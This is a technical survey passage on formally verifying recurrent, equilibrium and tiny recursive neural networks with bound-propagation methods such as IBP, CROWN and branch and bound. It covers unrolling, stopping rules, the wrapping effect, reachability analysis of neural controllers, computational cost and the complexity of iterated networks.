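# Formal verification of recursive and weight-tied neural networks via bound propagation

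## What bound propagation proves and why it expects a network without loops

Formal verification of neural networks produces mathematical proofs about the outputs of trained networks. A proof covers every input in a stated set, not just the ones someone has tested. Most current verifiers use bound propagation. They compute guaranteed lower and upper bounds on every value in the network for all inputs in the set, then derive the proof from the bounds on the output.

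Bound propagation was developed for feedforward networks, in which data pass once through a fixed series of layers. Weight-tied networks apply the same weights at several depths or time steps. The weight-tied part, or recursive block, takes its own output state as input, so a diagram of the model contains a loop. Verifiers are designed for diagrams without loops, so what a proof about such a model means depends on how the loop was removed.

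### The robustness query

The property that verifiers most often check is local robustness. A classifier computes a score for each class and answers with the class that scores highest. Small, deliberately chosen changes to the input, known as adversarial perturbations, can change that answer. Take an input x₀ whose true class is t, and a distance ε. The robustness query asks whether

z_y(x) − z_t(x) ≤ 0 for every other class y and every x within ε of x₀,

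where z_y(x) is the score of class y. Distance here usually means the largest change to any single coordinate, so for an image no pixel may move by more than ε. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, treat this as one case of a linear specification, cᵀz + d ≤ 0, where z is the vector of scores and c and d encode the property. Many other useful properties fit the same form.

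A failed attack does not prove that no permitted input is misclassified. Gowal and colleagues give the example of a small convolutional network classifying a handwritten eight. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that follows the network's gradients towards a misclassification, ran for 200 iterations from 10 random starting points at ε = 0.1, and the network still classified the worst image it found as an eight. Exhaustive search found a permitted image that the network classified as a two.

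Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) point out in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* that finding the smallest harmful perturbation is NP-complete for networks built from ReLUs, units that compute max(0, v). Reluplex, an early exact solver, could take several hours on a network with 5 inputs, 5 outputs and 300 neurons. Bound propagation instead computes a set that certainly contains all the possible outputs but may be larger than the exact set. If everything in that set satisfies the property, the network does too.

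A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it settles every query given enough time. A single pass of bound propagation is sound but incomplete. When its bounds are too loose, it returns "unknown", which is not evidence that the network is fragile. The usual summary figure is verified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust at a stated ε. This is a lower bound on the share that is both correctly classified and robust, because any input the verifier can't settle counts as not robust.

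The soundness theorems assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round. LeCates and Wu (2026) state in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* that their tool, like other leading verifiers, is sound only up to floating-point rounding.

### Intervals

Interval bound propagation (IBP) keeps one interval per neuron and forgets how neurons depend on each other. Suppose a layer computes Wz + b, and the intervals of its inputs have centres μ and radii r. The intervals of its outputs then have

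centre μ′ = Wμ + b and radius r′ = |W| r,

where |W| is the weight matrix with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The absolute values are there because the worst case pushes each input in whichever direction its weight makes harmful, so the deviations add up and never cancel. For an increasing activation such as ReLU, tanh or the sigmoid, it is enough to apply the function to the two ends of the interval. The whole computation costs about as much as two ordinary passes through the network. At the end the verifier compares the upper limit of each rival class with the lower limit of the true class. Gowal and colleagues tighten that last comparison by merging the final linear layer with the specification, so that the verifier bounds the difference between two scores directly.

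A toy network shows how IBP loses precision. Its single input x ranges from −1 to 1, its two hidden neurons compute a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(x + 2), and its output is F = b − a. Suppose F is the margin by which the true class leads, and the task is to prove that F stays above 0.5. The claim is true, because F ranges from 1 to 2. But IBP finds that a lies between 0 and 1 and b between 1 and 3, so it concludes only that F lies between 0 and 3, which doesn't prove the claim. To reach the lower bound of 0, x would have to be −1 (giving b = 1) and 1 (giving a = 1) at the same time.

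In an ordinarily trained network, such losses accumulate from layer to layer. Gowal and colleagues reduced them by training the network against its own interval bounds, so that it learned weights for which the bounds were fairly tight. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, their verified error rate at ε = 0.3 was 8.05%, compared with 19.32% for the best earlier method. They computed their error rates with an exact solver and counted an image as an error if the solver ran out of time.

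### Lines in place of intervals

Linear relaxation tracks the dependence on x. Zhang and colleagues introduced the standard version, CROWN, which encloses each nonlinearity between two straight lines and carries linear functions back to the input.

Suppose a ReLU's input v lies between ℓ and u. If u ≤ 0, the output is always zero, and if ℓ ≥ 0, the output is v, so neither case needs approximation. If ℓ < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, and the verifier has to relax it by bounding the output between two lines. The upper line, u(v − ℓ)/(u − ℓ), joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph on this interval. The lower line is αv, where α can be any slope from 0 to 1.

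In the toy network b is stable and equals x + 2 exactly. Neuron a is unstable, with upper line (x + 1)/2 and lower line αx. Since F = b − a, neuron a enters with a negative coefficient, and the smallest F goes with the largest a. A lower bound on F therefore takes the upper line for a:

F ≥ (x + 2) − (x + 1)/2 = (x + 3)/2 ≥ 1.

That proves the claim, and in this case the bound is exact. The upper bound on F uses the lower line for a, giving F ≤ 2 + (1 − α)x. With α = 0 the bound is 3, no better than IBP, and with α = 1 it is 2, the true maximum. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient descent. Any slope in the permitted range gives a sound bound, so a poor search can only loosen the bound.

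In a deep network the same substitution runs from the output back to the input. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial on the verifier of that name, set out the procedure for any computation graph, meaning a diagram whose nodes are elementary operations and whose edges carry values between them. To bound F from below, the algorithm gives the output node the coefficient 1 and every other node the coefficient 0. It then takes up a node and replaces it with a linear function of the nodes that feed it. Where the node's coefficient is positive it uses the lower line, and where the coefficient is negative the upper. It adds the resulting coefficients to those already waiting at the feeding nodes, adds the intercepts to a running constant, and moves on. When only the input x still carries coefficients, the result is a guarantee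 of the form

F(x) ≥ aᵀx + β for every x in the set.

The minimum of a linear function over a box is easy to compute because it occurs where each coordinate of x is at its lower bound if its coefficient is positive and at its upper bound if its coefficient is negative. If the minimum is above zero, the verifier has proved F > 0.

One backward pass takes about as much computation as a gradient. However, the lines that bound each unstable neuron depend on the interval of that neuron's input, so the verifier needs those intervals first. Running the whole backward pass again with that neuron as the output gives the tightest intervals, while interval bound propagation (IBP) gives looser ones with less computation. The computation needed for tight intervals therefore grows with the number of nonlinear nodes in the graph, which matters once a model applies its block dozens of times.

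### Branch and bound

If a bound is too loose, the verifier can use branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. In the toy network, a single split at x = 0 lets even IBP prove the claim. On the negative half, a is 0 and b is at least 1. On the positive half, a is at most 1 and b is at least 2. F is therefore at least 1 on both halves.

Splitting helps because a smaller set gives tighter linear bounds and leaves fewer ReLUs unstable. Li and colleagues describe two rules for choosing the cut. One splits the longest side of the box, and the other splits the coordinate with the largest product of width and coefficient size in the current linear bound. A verifier can also split on a neuron, with separate cases for v ≥ 0 and v ≤ 0. With N unstable neurons this gives up to 2^N cases, so completeness "given enough time" may have little practical value. Alpha-beta-CROWN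 usually starts with a PGD attack, then computes bounds once without splitting, and only then branches, under a time limit. If the limit expires, the result is "unknown".

This combination is the current state of the art. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that alpha-beta-CROWN took first place among thirteen ranked tools. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. The organisers could check a claimed counterexample by running the network on it, but they had no equally direct way to check a claimed proof, because the right answer to a query is generally not known beforehand. They therefore detect an unsound proof mainly when another tool produces a valid counterexample.

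The descriptions of three entrants, alpha-beta-CROWN, NNV and PyRAT, include recurrent networks among the supported architectures. But the overview of the contest's benchmarks lists fully connected, convolutional, residual and transformer networks, and no recurrent ones. The contest is therefore good evidence of these tools' strength on feedforward graphs, but provides little evidence of how they handle loops.

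### Why a loop stops the backward pass

Many networks have branches. A residual connection, for instance, sends a value both into the next layer and around it. Early linear-relaxation tools needed a new derivation for each such architecture. In *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) replaced these derivations with one algorithm for what they call general computational graphs. They released it as the library auto_LiRPA, which alpha-beta-CROWN uses to compute its bounds. However, they define a computational graph as a directed acyclic graph, one in which no path along the arrows returns to its start, and Li and colleagues keep that definition.

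Bound propagation expects a network without loops because of the order in which the backward pass must process nodes. A node that feeds several others receives coefficients from each of them, and the algorithm must add these up before processing the node, because the sign of the total determines which bounding line is safe. For each node, the algorithm therefore counts the unprocessed nodes that use its output, and it queues the node only when that count reaches zero. LeCates and Wu use the same rule in their C++ tool to guarantee correct results where paths join.

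The algorithm fails when a block's output feeds both the final layer and, through a loop, the block's own input. Processing the final layer reduces the output's count of unprocessed users from two to one. The remaining user is the block's input, but the block and its input must each be processed before the other. The queue empties while the coefficients are still in the middle of the graph, and the soundness theorem does not apply. Ignoring the count would not help, because the algorithm would then propagate the coefficients around the loop forever.

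Forward methods such as IBP have the same problem with loops, because they need the intervals of a node's inputs before they can compute the node's own interval. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026), a framework for verified machine learning in the proof assistant Lean, states that a graph has no directed cycles if and only if its nodes can be ordered so that each comes after every node it depends on. ONNX, the file format in which most verifiers receive their networks, also requires such an order.

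Bound propagation can handle shared weights. If the same matrix appears at fifty nodes of an acyclic graph, the algorithm treats them as fifty layers with identical weights. A feedback edge, however, leaves the number of times a block runs unspecified, so the graph does not yet define a function of x.

Converting a model to a file can fix the number of passes through the loop without anyone having chosen it. George and colleagues warn that export by tracing, which records the operations of one run, can miss control flow. If the traced run went through the loop eight times, the file may contain eight copies of the block, and the proof will cover only the eight-pass network.

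### Three families of weight-tied models

A recurrent network processes a sequence by combining the previous state with a new piece of input at each step, s_k = f(s_{k−1}, x_k), where x_k might be the k-th word of a sentence. The number of steps equals the length of the sequence, so it is known for any given input but has no fixed limit across inputs. An adversary who may perturb the whole sequence can introduce a new disturbance to the state at every step. Common variants such as the LSTM use tanh and sigmoid functions, which is one reason Zhang and colleagues gave for extending bound propagation beyond ReLU.

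Equilibrium models keep the input x fixed and apply the block f repeatedly until the state stops changing. The output is computed from this fixed point, a state z* with z* = f(z*, x). The number of steps a numerical solver takes to reach it, whether ten or a hundred, is not part of the model's definition. The equation alone determines the output if it has exactly one solution, which holds only under certain conditions on the weights.

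Tiny recursive models are the newest of the three. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) proposed them for puzzles such as Sudoku and mazes. The model keeps an embedding of the question x, a current answer y and a latent state z, a vector that serves as working memory. One small network updates the latent state n times, z ← f(x + y + z), and then the answer once, y ← f(y + z). Only the presence of x in the input distinguishes the two kinds of update. The model repeats this cycle T times in each supervision step, named for the correction the model receives after each step in training. The next step starts from the y and z that the last one produced, and the model runs up to 16 steps.

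The best configuration on Sudoku used n = 6, T = 3 and a network of two layers. One cycle calls the network seven times, three cycles make 21 calls, and two layers per call give

T × (n + 1) × layers = 3 × 7 × 2 = 42

layer evaluations per supervision step, the figure that Jolicoeur-Martineau reports as effective depth. Over all 16 supervision steps the same formula gives 672. In the unrolled graph of a single supervision step, the question x feeds 18 of the 21 calls, so a perturbation of the question enters the computation 18 times.

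The layer count also understates the verifier's work, because each layer contains several nonlinear operations. *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2026) describes these as transformer-style layers that mix information between positions using either self-attention or a small feedforward network. Some of the operations multiply two uncertain quantities, which calls for bounding planes instead of the two lines used for a ReLU. Alpha-beta-CROWN has relaxations for multiplication and softmax, so loose bounds and the amount of computation are bigger obstacles than missing support.

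A shallower loop would be easier to verify but solves fewer puzzles. The full model, with 5 million parameters, solved 87.4% of the test Sudokus. Accuracy fell to 73.7% at a depth of 12 (n = 2, T = 2).

Nothing in the design of tiny recursive models makes them equilibrium models, though verification would be easier if they were. The training method for their larger predecessor, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, was justified by assuming that the model's states reach a fixed point. Jolicoeur-Martineau observed that the changes in those states stayed well above zero in the predecessor's own published example, and dropped the assumption. She also tried replacing the recursion with a fixed-point solver, which slowed training and lowered accuracy. Some later designs do rely on fixed points. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) mentions a Contraction Mapping Model, which enforces convergence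 to a stable equilibrium, and Equilibrium Reasoners, whose fixed points are the solutions. Each recursive model therefore has to be checked for a fixed point worth proving things about.

### Three claims a proof might make

The most limited claim is that, for every input within ε, the output after exactly K passes through the block has the right class. This suits a model that always runs K passes, but it is harder to apply when the number of passes depends on the input. In training, for example, tiny recursive models use a learned halting score that can end the supervision steps early. Inputs within ε might then stop at different steps, so a proof for one K would cover only some of them. Bounds also tend to widen as K grows.

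A stronger claim covers any number of steps. Analyzing a finite number of copies of the block cannot prove it, so the proof typically uses an inductive invariant, which is a set of states that contains all the starting states and for which the block maps every state in the set to a state in the set. If every state in the set gives the right class, the model's answer is right after any number of steps.

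The third possible claim is about the fixed point, the limit of the iteration. This is the natural claim for an equilibrium model, whose intermediate states have no meaning of their own. A real solver stops slightly short of the fixed point, so applying the result to the computed output requires an additional bound on that gap.

A property can hold after two steps and in the limit but fail after one step. Suppose the state starts anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1, each step multiplies it by −0.9, and the property is that the state is above −0.5. After two steps the state lies between 0.729 and 0.891, and in the limit it is 0, so the property holds in both cases. After one step the state lies between −0.99 and −0.81, so the property fails for every starting point. Proofs for two steps and for the limit would both be correct, but neither would guarantee the property for someone who stopped the model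 after one step. A proof for every number of steps does cover each particular K. It also covers the limit if the states converge and the scores depend continuously on them, except that a strict lead over a rival class may shrink to a tie there.

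## Unrolling the loop: what is preserved and why the bounds widen

The most direct way to remove a loop is to unroll it, replacing K passes through the recursive block with K copies of the block in a loop-free graph. The unrolled graph computes the same function as K passes of the original. But when a verifier propagates bounds through the graph, the bounds can widen at every copy even while the real states are drawing closer together.

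### K copies and K passes

Let f be the block, x the input, z₀ the starting state and g the layer that maps the last state to the answer. The original model computes z_k = f(z_{k−1}, x) for k = 1 to K and returns g(z_K). The unrolled graph has K copies of f with the same weights. The first copy receives z₀ and x, so it outputs z₁. Each later copy receives x and the previous copy's output, so if copy k − 1 outputs z_{k−1}, copy k outputs f(z_{k−1}, x) = z_k. By induction, copy K outputs z_K, so both models return the same answer for every x, and a sound proof about one is a proof about the other at that K.

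*Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (2020) calls the unrolled network "completely equivalent" to the original, up to the chosen number of steps. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (2025) relies on the same equivalence to track a perturbation through a finite number of time steps. Unrolling duplicates the connections only in the verifier's graph. A deployed recurrent network reuses them from one cycle to the next, as *Going in circles is the way forward* (2020) points out.

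In an unrolled equilibrium model or tiny recursive model, all the copies must read x from one shared node. If each copy had its own input node, the verifier would also have to cover cases where the copies receive different inputs, which never happens in the original model. A proof would still be sound, but it would be harder to obtain. In a recurrent network that reads a sequence, each step does have its own input, so separate nodes are correct.

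A block with a two-dimensional state (p, q) is enough to show most of what happens after unrolling. It has the form z → ReLU(Wz + b), with W = 0.7·[[1, −1], [1, 1]] and b = (10, −4), so one pass computes

p ← ReLU(0.7p − 0.7q + 10) and q ← ReLU(0.7p + 0.7q − 4).

The point (10, 10) is a fixed point. Near it, both ReLUs are active, meaning that their inputs are positive and left unchanged, so each pass rotates the deviation from (10, 10) by 45 degrees and shrinks it by about 1%. Suppose the starting state can be anywhere in a box of half-width 0.1 centred on the fixed point. The corners of the box are about 0.1414 from the fixed point, and every pass shrinks distances, so no state is more than 0.142 from it.

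Suppose the property is that both coordinates are within 0.1 of 10. After two passes, the box has rotated by 90 degrees and is aligned with the axes again, with half-width 0.098, so the property holds. After three passes, the box is tilted by 45 degrees and extends 0.137 from its centre along each axis, so the property fails. It holds after every even number of passes and fails after every odd number up to 33. A proof for K = 2 therefore does not show whether the property holds for K = 3.

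### When the input decides how long the loop runs

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes the graph of a recurrent network as an infinite family of acyclic graphs, one for each number of steps. The length of the input sequence determines which graph to use, so a twelve-word sentence needs the graph with twelve steps. The textbook contrasts this with ordinary programs, where the number of loop iterations can be a complicated function of the input.

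Some weight-tied models are like those programs. An equilibrium solver usually stops when the state has almost stopped moving, and a learned halting score can end a recursion early. Suppose the two-dimensional block runs until a pass moves the state by less than 0.05. It stops after one pass if it starts at the fixed point, but after 77 if it starts at a corner of the start box, so no single number of copies reproduces this model on the whole box.

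The developer can avoid this problem by removing the stopping rule, always running K passes, and proving the property for that K. The proof then covers the modified model, so the deployed system must also run K passes every time. It therefore loses the savings in computation that early stopping was meant to provide.

The alternative is to keep the rule and check every step at which the model could stop. Let h be a score that ends the loop the first time it is positive. For each k up to the maximum, the verifier must show:

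if h(z₁) ≤ 0, …, h(z_{k−1}) ≤ 0 and h(z_k) > 0, then the answer read from z_k has the right class.

The rule must also cap the number of passes, and the answer at the cap needs a similar check for inputs that never trigger a stop. All these conditions fit on one graph, since the graph with the most copies contains the shorter ones. Li and colleagues describe how alpha-beta-CROWN handles such conditions. The user rewrites "if A then B" as "either not A, or B", and the verifier accepts a piece of the input set as soon as its bounds prove one of the alternatives. For example, if the upper bound on h(z_k) is negative over the whole set, the model can't stop at step k, so the answer there doesn't matter. If the lower bound is positive, every run has ended by step k, so the later copies don't matter.

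A simpler check ignores h and proves that the answer is right at every possible stopping step for every input in the set. The check is sound, but it can fail on a robust model that gives wrong answers at early steps where it would never stop. A tiny recursive model that used its halting score when deployed would have up to 16 stopping points, one per supervision step.

Feedforward networks with early exits, which can return an answer from an intermediate layer, raise the same problem without a loop. *Bridging Efficiency and Safety* (Elboher, Raviv et al., 2025) defines a robustness property for these conditional paths and shows how to check it with off-the-shelf solvers. Existing verifiers can therefore handle a stopping rule, as long as the property includes it.

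### Forgotten dependence

Even with K fixed, the bounds can be loose. IBP multiplies the half-widths by |W|, which here is 0.7·[[1, 1], [1, 1]]. If both coordinates have half-width r, the next pass gives both a half-width of 0.7r + 0.7r = 1.4r. The interval therefore grows by 40% per step even though the actual set of reachable values shrinks.

| Passes | IBP half-width | True half-width |
|---|---|---|
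| 1 | 0.140 | 0.140 |
| 2 | 0.196 | 0.098 |
| 4 | 0.384 | 0.096 |
| 8 | 1.476 | 0.092 |
| 13 | 7.937 | 0.124 |
| 14 | 11.112 | 0.087 |

At step 14, the interval for the input of each ReLU runs from about −1.1 to 21.1, so IBP can no longer prove that the ReLUs are always active, although their true inputs never fall below 9.85.

The bounds on p and q are exact after one pass, as the first row shows. They loosen in later passes because each pass encloses its result in a new axis-aligned box, which discards the dependence between p and q. A square rotated by 45 degrees needs a box √2 times as wide, so each pass multiplies the box's width by about 1.4 (√2 × 0.99), although the true set shrinks by a factor of 0.99. The next pass rotates this larger box as if all its corners were reachable, and the error compounds. Numerical analysts call this the wrapping effect.

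*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) reports that IBP widths grow like ρᵏ after k layers, where ρ is the spectral radius of |W|, the size of its largest eigenvalue. In the example, ρ is 1.4, while the spectral radius of W itself is 0.99. In an ordinary network, each layer has its own matrix, so some layers may offset the growth caused by others. In a weight-tied network, IBP applies the same |W| on every pass, so the width grows exponentially with the number of passes if ρ is above one and the ReLUs stay active.

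Linear relaxation avoids this loss by carrying coefficients backward through the whole graph. To bound p after two passes, it starts with the coefficients (1, 0) on the final state. One copy back, these become (0.7, −0.7). At the starting state, the coefficient of p is 0.7·0.7 − 0.7·0.7 = 0, and that of q is −0.7·0.7 − 0.7·0.7 = −0.98. The two paths from the starting p to the final p cancel, but IBP loses this cancellation because it adds their absolute values. After eight passes, the linear calculation gives the exact half-width, 0.092, and it remains exact for any K as long as the verifier can prove that every ReLU is active.

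### Relaxation error fed back through the block

Bounds can also widen when the verifier keeps track of every dependence. Take the same block with a much larger start box, in which p and q each range from 0 to 20. The inputs of the first two ReLUs are

v₁ = 0.7p − 0.7q + 10 and v₂ = 0.7p + 0.7q − 4,

and both range from −4 to 24. Both neurons are therefore unstable, with upper line (6/7)(v + 4) and lower line αv.

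In the second copy, the first ReLU has the input

w = 0.7·ReLU(v₁) − 0.7·ReLU(v₂) + 10.

The smallest value of w is 0.2, so this ReLU is always active. But to bound w from below, the verifier must use the lower line for v₁ and the upper line for v₂. The best slope, α = 6/7, gives w ≥ 16 − 0.84q. This bound is −0.8 at q = 20, so the verifier must treat the neuron as unstable and relax it too. The error from this second relaxation then enters the third copy. In a weight-tied model every copy is the same block, so a block that amplifies errors does so at every pass.

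Branch and bound can remove this error, but only if it also uses the information gained by splitting. Consider the case v₁ ≤ 0 and v₂ ≥ 0. Here w = 10 − 0.7v₂, and its minimum over the full start box is −6.8, which is worse than before the split. That calculation includes starting points at which v₁ is positive, which don't belong to this case. A method called β-CROWN, the source of the "beta" in alpha-beta-CROWN, adds a multiple of the split condition to the bound. Since v₁ is at most zero in this case, adding βv₁ with β ≥ 0 can only lower the expression and still gives a valid lower bound. With β = 0.7,

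w ≥ w + 0.7v₁ = 19.8 − 0.98q ≥ 0.2,

which is exact. In the other cases w is also at least 0.2, so the verifier can now treat the neuron as active. But this took a split in the first copy. With two unstable neurons in every copy, K copies could require up to 4ᴷ cases.

The two sources of looseness need different remedies. Analysing several copies together recovers the dependence that intervals lose, but it doesn't tighten the linear bounds on a ReLU. Tightening those requires smaller sets, better slopes or more splitting.

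### One step at a time or the whole graph at once

A verifier can keep only one copy of the block at a time, instead of a large unrolled graph, by bounding one pass, putting a box around the resulting states, and using that box as the input to the next pass. Li and colleagues recommend this for scalable analysis of systems that evolve in time. But in the two-dimensional example, even a perfect solver for a single pass would produce the same half-widths as IBP (0.14, 0.196 and so on), because the box between passes causes all the loss.

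Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab (2022), in *One-Shot Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Dynamical Systems*, compared step-by-step analysis with one-shot analysis, which bounds the whole unrolled graph directly. They proved that one-shot bounds are at least as tight as step-by-step bounds for a broad class of verifiers, under three conditions. First, the verifier must be what they call separable, meaning that it minimises a linear function subject to constraints on each node, and the constraints on different nodes share no auxiliary variables. Second, it must describe the states by limits in a fixed set of directions, such as those perpendicular to the sides of a box. Third, both analyses must use the same constraints at each node.

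The lower bound from the step-by-step analysis can't be higher than the one from the whole graph, because the step-by-step analysis minimises the same function over a larger set. Any values that satisfy the constraints of the whole graph also satisfy those of the step-by-step analysis, since one can use the same values on both sides of each box. The step-by-step analysis also allows combinations that the whole graph rules out.

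CROWN's backward pass meets the separability condition, as do linear programming and the complete verifiers for ReLU networks. Chen and colleagues couldn't find a separable problem behind forward linear propagation, which works from input to output and expresses each neuron as a linear function of the input. They also found a counterexample for it, which shows that unrolling alone doesn't guarantee tighter bounds. On a ReLU network that imitates a two-dimensional oscillator, the forward method gave looser boxes when applied to the whole graph than when applied step by step, while the backward method gave tighter ones.

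The third condition also needs care in practice, because the two analyses usually compute different intervals and so choose different lines around a ReLU. Whole-graph intervals tend to be narrower, which helps. But if a tool chooses new slopes for each interval, the two analyses use different constraints, so the theorem doesn't directly cover the comparison.

In their first experiment, Chen and colleagues used a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons to imitate a cart balancing a pole under a controller. They bounded the four state variables by linear programming. The step-by-step boxes were already very loose by step 8, while whole-graph analysis gave informative boxes for 30 steps. But for eight steps, the solver took 161.3 seconds on the whole graph and 3.1 seconds step by step.

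The second experiment used CROWN-style backward propagation on a version with a separate controller and bounded disturbances. Whole-graph analysis was again tighter but took 2.22 seconds, compared with 1.01 for the other method. The test ended after three steps because both methods became too conservative beyond that, so for this system the tighter bounds soon lost their practical value. The theorem establishes which method is tighter, but not that either is tight enough to prove anything.

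An intermediate option is to analyse several copies together. Chen and colleagues suggest treating the number of copies as a tuning parameter and making it as large as time and memory allow. Two copies are enough in the two-dimensional example. After two passes the true set is again aligned with the axes, so putting a box around it loses nothing, and the half-width after eight passes is the exact 0.092. Another option is to bound the set in more directions. Chen and colleagues found that using eight sides instead of four narrowed the gap between the two methods on the oscillator, but they note that choosing good directions remains difficult in systems with many dimensions. For the two-dimensional block, adding the diagonal directions removes the gap, because a square turned by 45 degrees fits an eight-sided template exactly.

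### Controllers as iterated networks

Much of this work comes from control engineering, where the loop includes a physical system. A neural network takes a vehicle's state as input and outputs an action, the vehicle moves, and the network receives the new state. The controller and the equations of motion together form the recursive block. The safety property often has to hold at every step, whereas a puzzle solver may need only its last state to be right.

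Error compounds in the same way in neural-network control systems. Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe (2022), in *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes*, observe that precise methods exist for the physical system and the network separately, but converting between the two methods' set representations loses dependencies in every control cycle, and the accumulated error soon makes the result useless. Their method addresses this conversion.

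*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, September 2026) brings the loop closer to standard neural network verification by unrolling the controller and the equations of motion into one acyclic graph, with linear bounds around the nonlinear equations. Its verifier, CLIPPER, applies bound propagation and branch and bound to this graph. By default, it puts a box around the state after every step. If the boxes are too loose to prove the property, it propagates linear functions of the starting state and the disturbances across the steps, but still uses the boxes as the intervals over which it constructs the linear bounds.

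CLIPPER can also split an intermediate state. For example, it might divide the runs by whether the vehicle's speed at step 15 is above or below some value. Every later calculation that uses the speed then has a smaller range to cover. The verifier has to recompute the later boxes separately for each half, since bounds derived for one half needn't hold for the other. On two benchmarks, with the same limit of 96 subproblems, splitting intermediate states gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller in volume than splitting only the inputs, but took 15 to 25% longer.

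Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on twelve problems from ARCH-COMP 2025, a benchmark suite for neural network controllers, with horizons of 10 to 50 steps. CLIPPER proved six of the eight properties that hold and computed the reachable sets for the four problems whose properties don't hold. They count these ten problems as solved. The nearest competitor, CORA, solved eight. On one wheeled-vehicle problem, CLIPPER took 79.1 seconds, compared with 3,941 seconds for an earlier solver that encodes the whole problem as a mixed-integer program.

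CORA was faster on that problem, at 13.3 seconds, and on two navigation problems. It represents states by zonotopes, symmetric polytopes that can rotate with the set, while CLIPPER returns axis-aligned boxes. The motion in these problems rotates the set of states, and Akinwande and colleagues say the resulting wrapping error probably explains CORA's advantage. The same error multiplies the half-width by 1.4 in the two-dimensional block.

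These results show that bound propagation can handle dozens of copies of a small system. They are less direct evidence for recursive models, because the benchmark states have at most 12 coordinates, far fewer than the latent state of a transformer-style model. CLIPPER failed on two problems, one of which has only four state coordinates. Akinwande and colleagues converted the continuous motion into discrete steps before verification, so the proofs cover the resulting iterated map and not the motion between steps.

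### Time and memory

The computation needed for tight bounds grows faster than the number of copies, because the tightest intervals take a separate backward pass for each neuron. Suppose each copy has one layer and the verifier processes all the neurons of a layer together. The intervals at copy 1 require a pass through one layer, those at copy 2 a pass through two, and so on, for a total of

1 + 2 + … + K = K(K + 1)/2 layer-passes.

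The total therefore grows with K². The formula gives 903 layer-passes for the 42 layer evaluations in one supervision step of the tiny recursive model, and 226,128 for the 672 evaluations in all 16 steps. Sixteen times the depth thus requires about 250 times the work. Each layer-pass must also carry coefficients for every neuron it is bounding. Step-by-step analysis does the same amount of work for each copy, so its total work grows only in proportion to K.

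Using IBP intervals reduces the work to one forward and one backward pass, but the relaxation lines are then chosen from intervals that ignore dependence. In the original example with half-width 0.1, linear relaxation with IBP intervals is exact through 13 passes. At pass 14, the IBP interval runs from −1.1 to 21.1. Because it includes negative values, the verifier relaxes two ReLUs that are in fact always active, and its upper bound on p is 10.64 instead of the true maximum of 10.09.

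Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured a similar effect in feedforward networks. They split the verification of a network across two GPUs and used IBP for some of the intermediate intervals to limit communication between the GPUs. In a handwritten-digit classifier with layers of 256 neurons, the two-layer version's final bounds matched ordinary CROWN's almost to machine precision. With four layers they differed by 4 to 6, and with six layers by more than 700. The bounds remained sound but were of little use. The experiment shows how the error grows with depth, but it didn't measure the error in a loop because these networks had no tied weights.

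Unrolling makes complete verification even harder. According to *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, unrolling a network with n memory units over t steps adds (t − 1)·n nodes, and the difficulty of exact verification grows exponentially with network size. In 2020 this restricted unrolling to small networks and a few time steps. GPU-based verifiers have since raised that limit, but the worst case is still exponential.

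Weight tying saves some memory, because the verifier can store one weight matrix and use it at every copy, but the relaxation coefficients differ between copies. In the example with the large start box, the upper line for the first neuron has slope 0.86 at copy 1, where its input ranges from −4 to 24. At copy 2, the computed interval runs from −0.8 to 20.8, and the slope is 0.96. The second neuron needs relaxation lines at copy 1 but not at copy 2. Using copy 1's lines at every copy would be sound only if copy 1's intervals contained those of all later copies.

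The saving is therefore in weight storage, which is the smaller part of the memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin reduced weight storage by splitting each matrix across processors and assembling the full matrix when a layer needed it. The bounds were bit-for-bit identical, and peak memory on wide networks fell by 34 to 39%. During branch and bound, however, the slopes α took up most of the memory, because each unstable neuron has its own slope and the verifier processes many subproblems at once, each with its own set of slopes. Unrolling adds another set for every copy, and if the verifier also optimises slopes separately for each intermediate interval, their number grows with K².

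## Proofs that hold for any number of steps

A proof for every number of steps must rely on a property of the block itself, not on a finite number of copies of it. No algorithm can find such a proof in every case that needs one, but for some networks a few queries about a single pass are enough.

### How the difficulty grows with the number of steps

Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, studied the simplest kind of weight-tied network. A ReLU network N takes four numbers between 0 and 1, returns four such numbers, and receives its own output as its next input. "Width 4" means that no hidden layer has more than four neurons, although a single pass may go through many layers. A query specifies a set of starting states, Init, and a set of target states, Acc. It asks whether

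Nᵗ(x) is in Acc for some x in Init and some number of passes t.

If Acc contains the states that give a wrong answer, "yes" means a violation exists and "no" means the model is safe. Init and Acc are both defined by linear inequalities, so they are convex (each contains the line segment between any two of its points). For example, Init can be the box of images within ε of a given image. The hardness results hold even if both sets are boxes.

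The difficulty of the query depends on the limit on t:

| Limit on the number of passes | Difficulty of the query |
|---|---|
| Fixed, for a network of fixed depth | Polynomial time |
| T, written in unary | NP-complete |
| T, written in binary | NEXP-complete |
| None | Undecidable |

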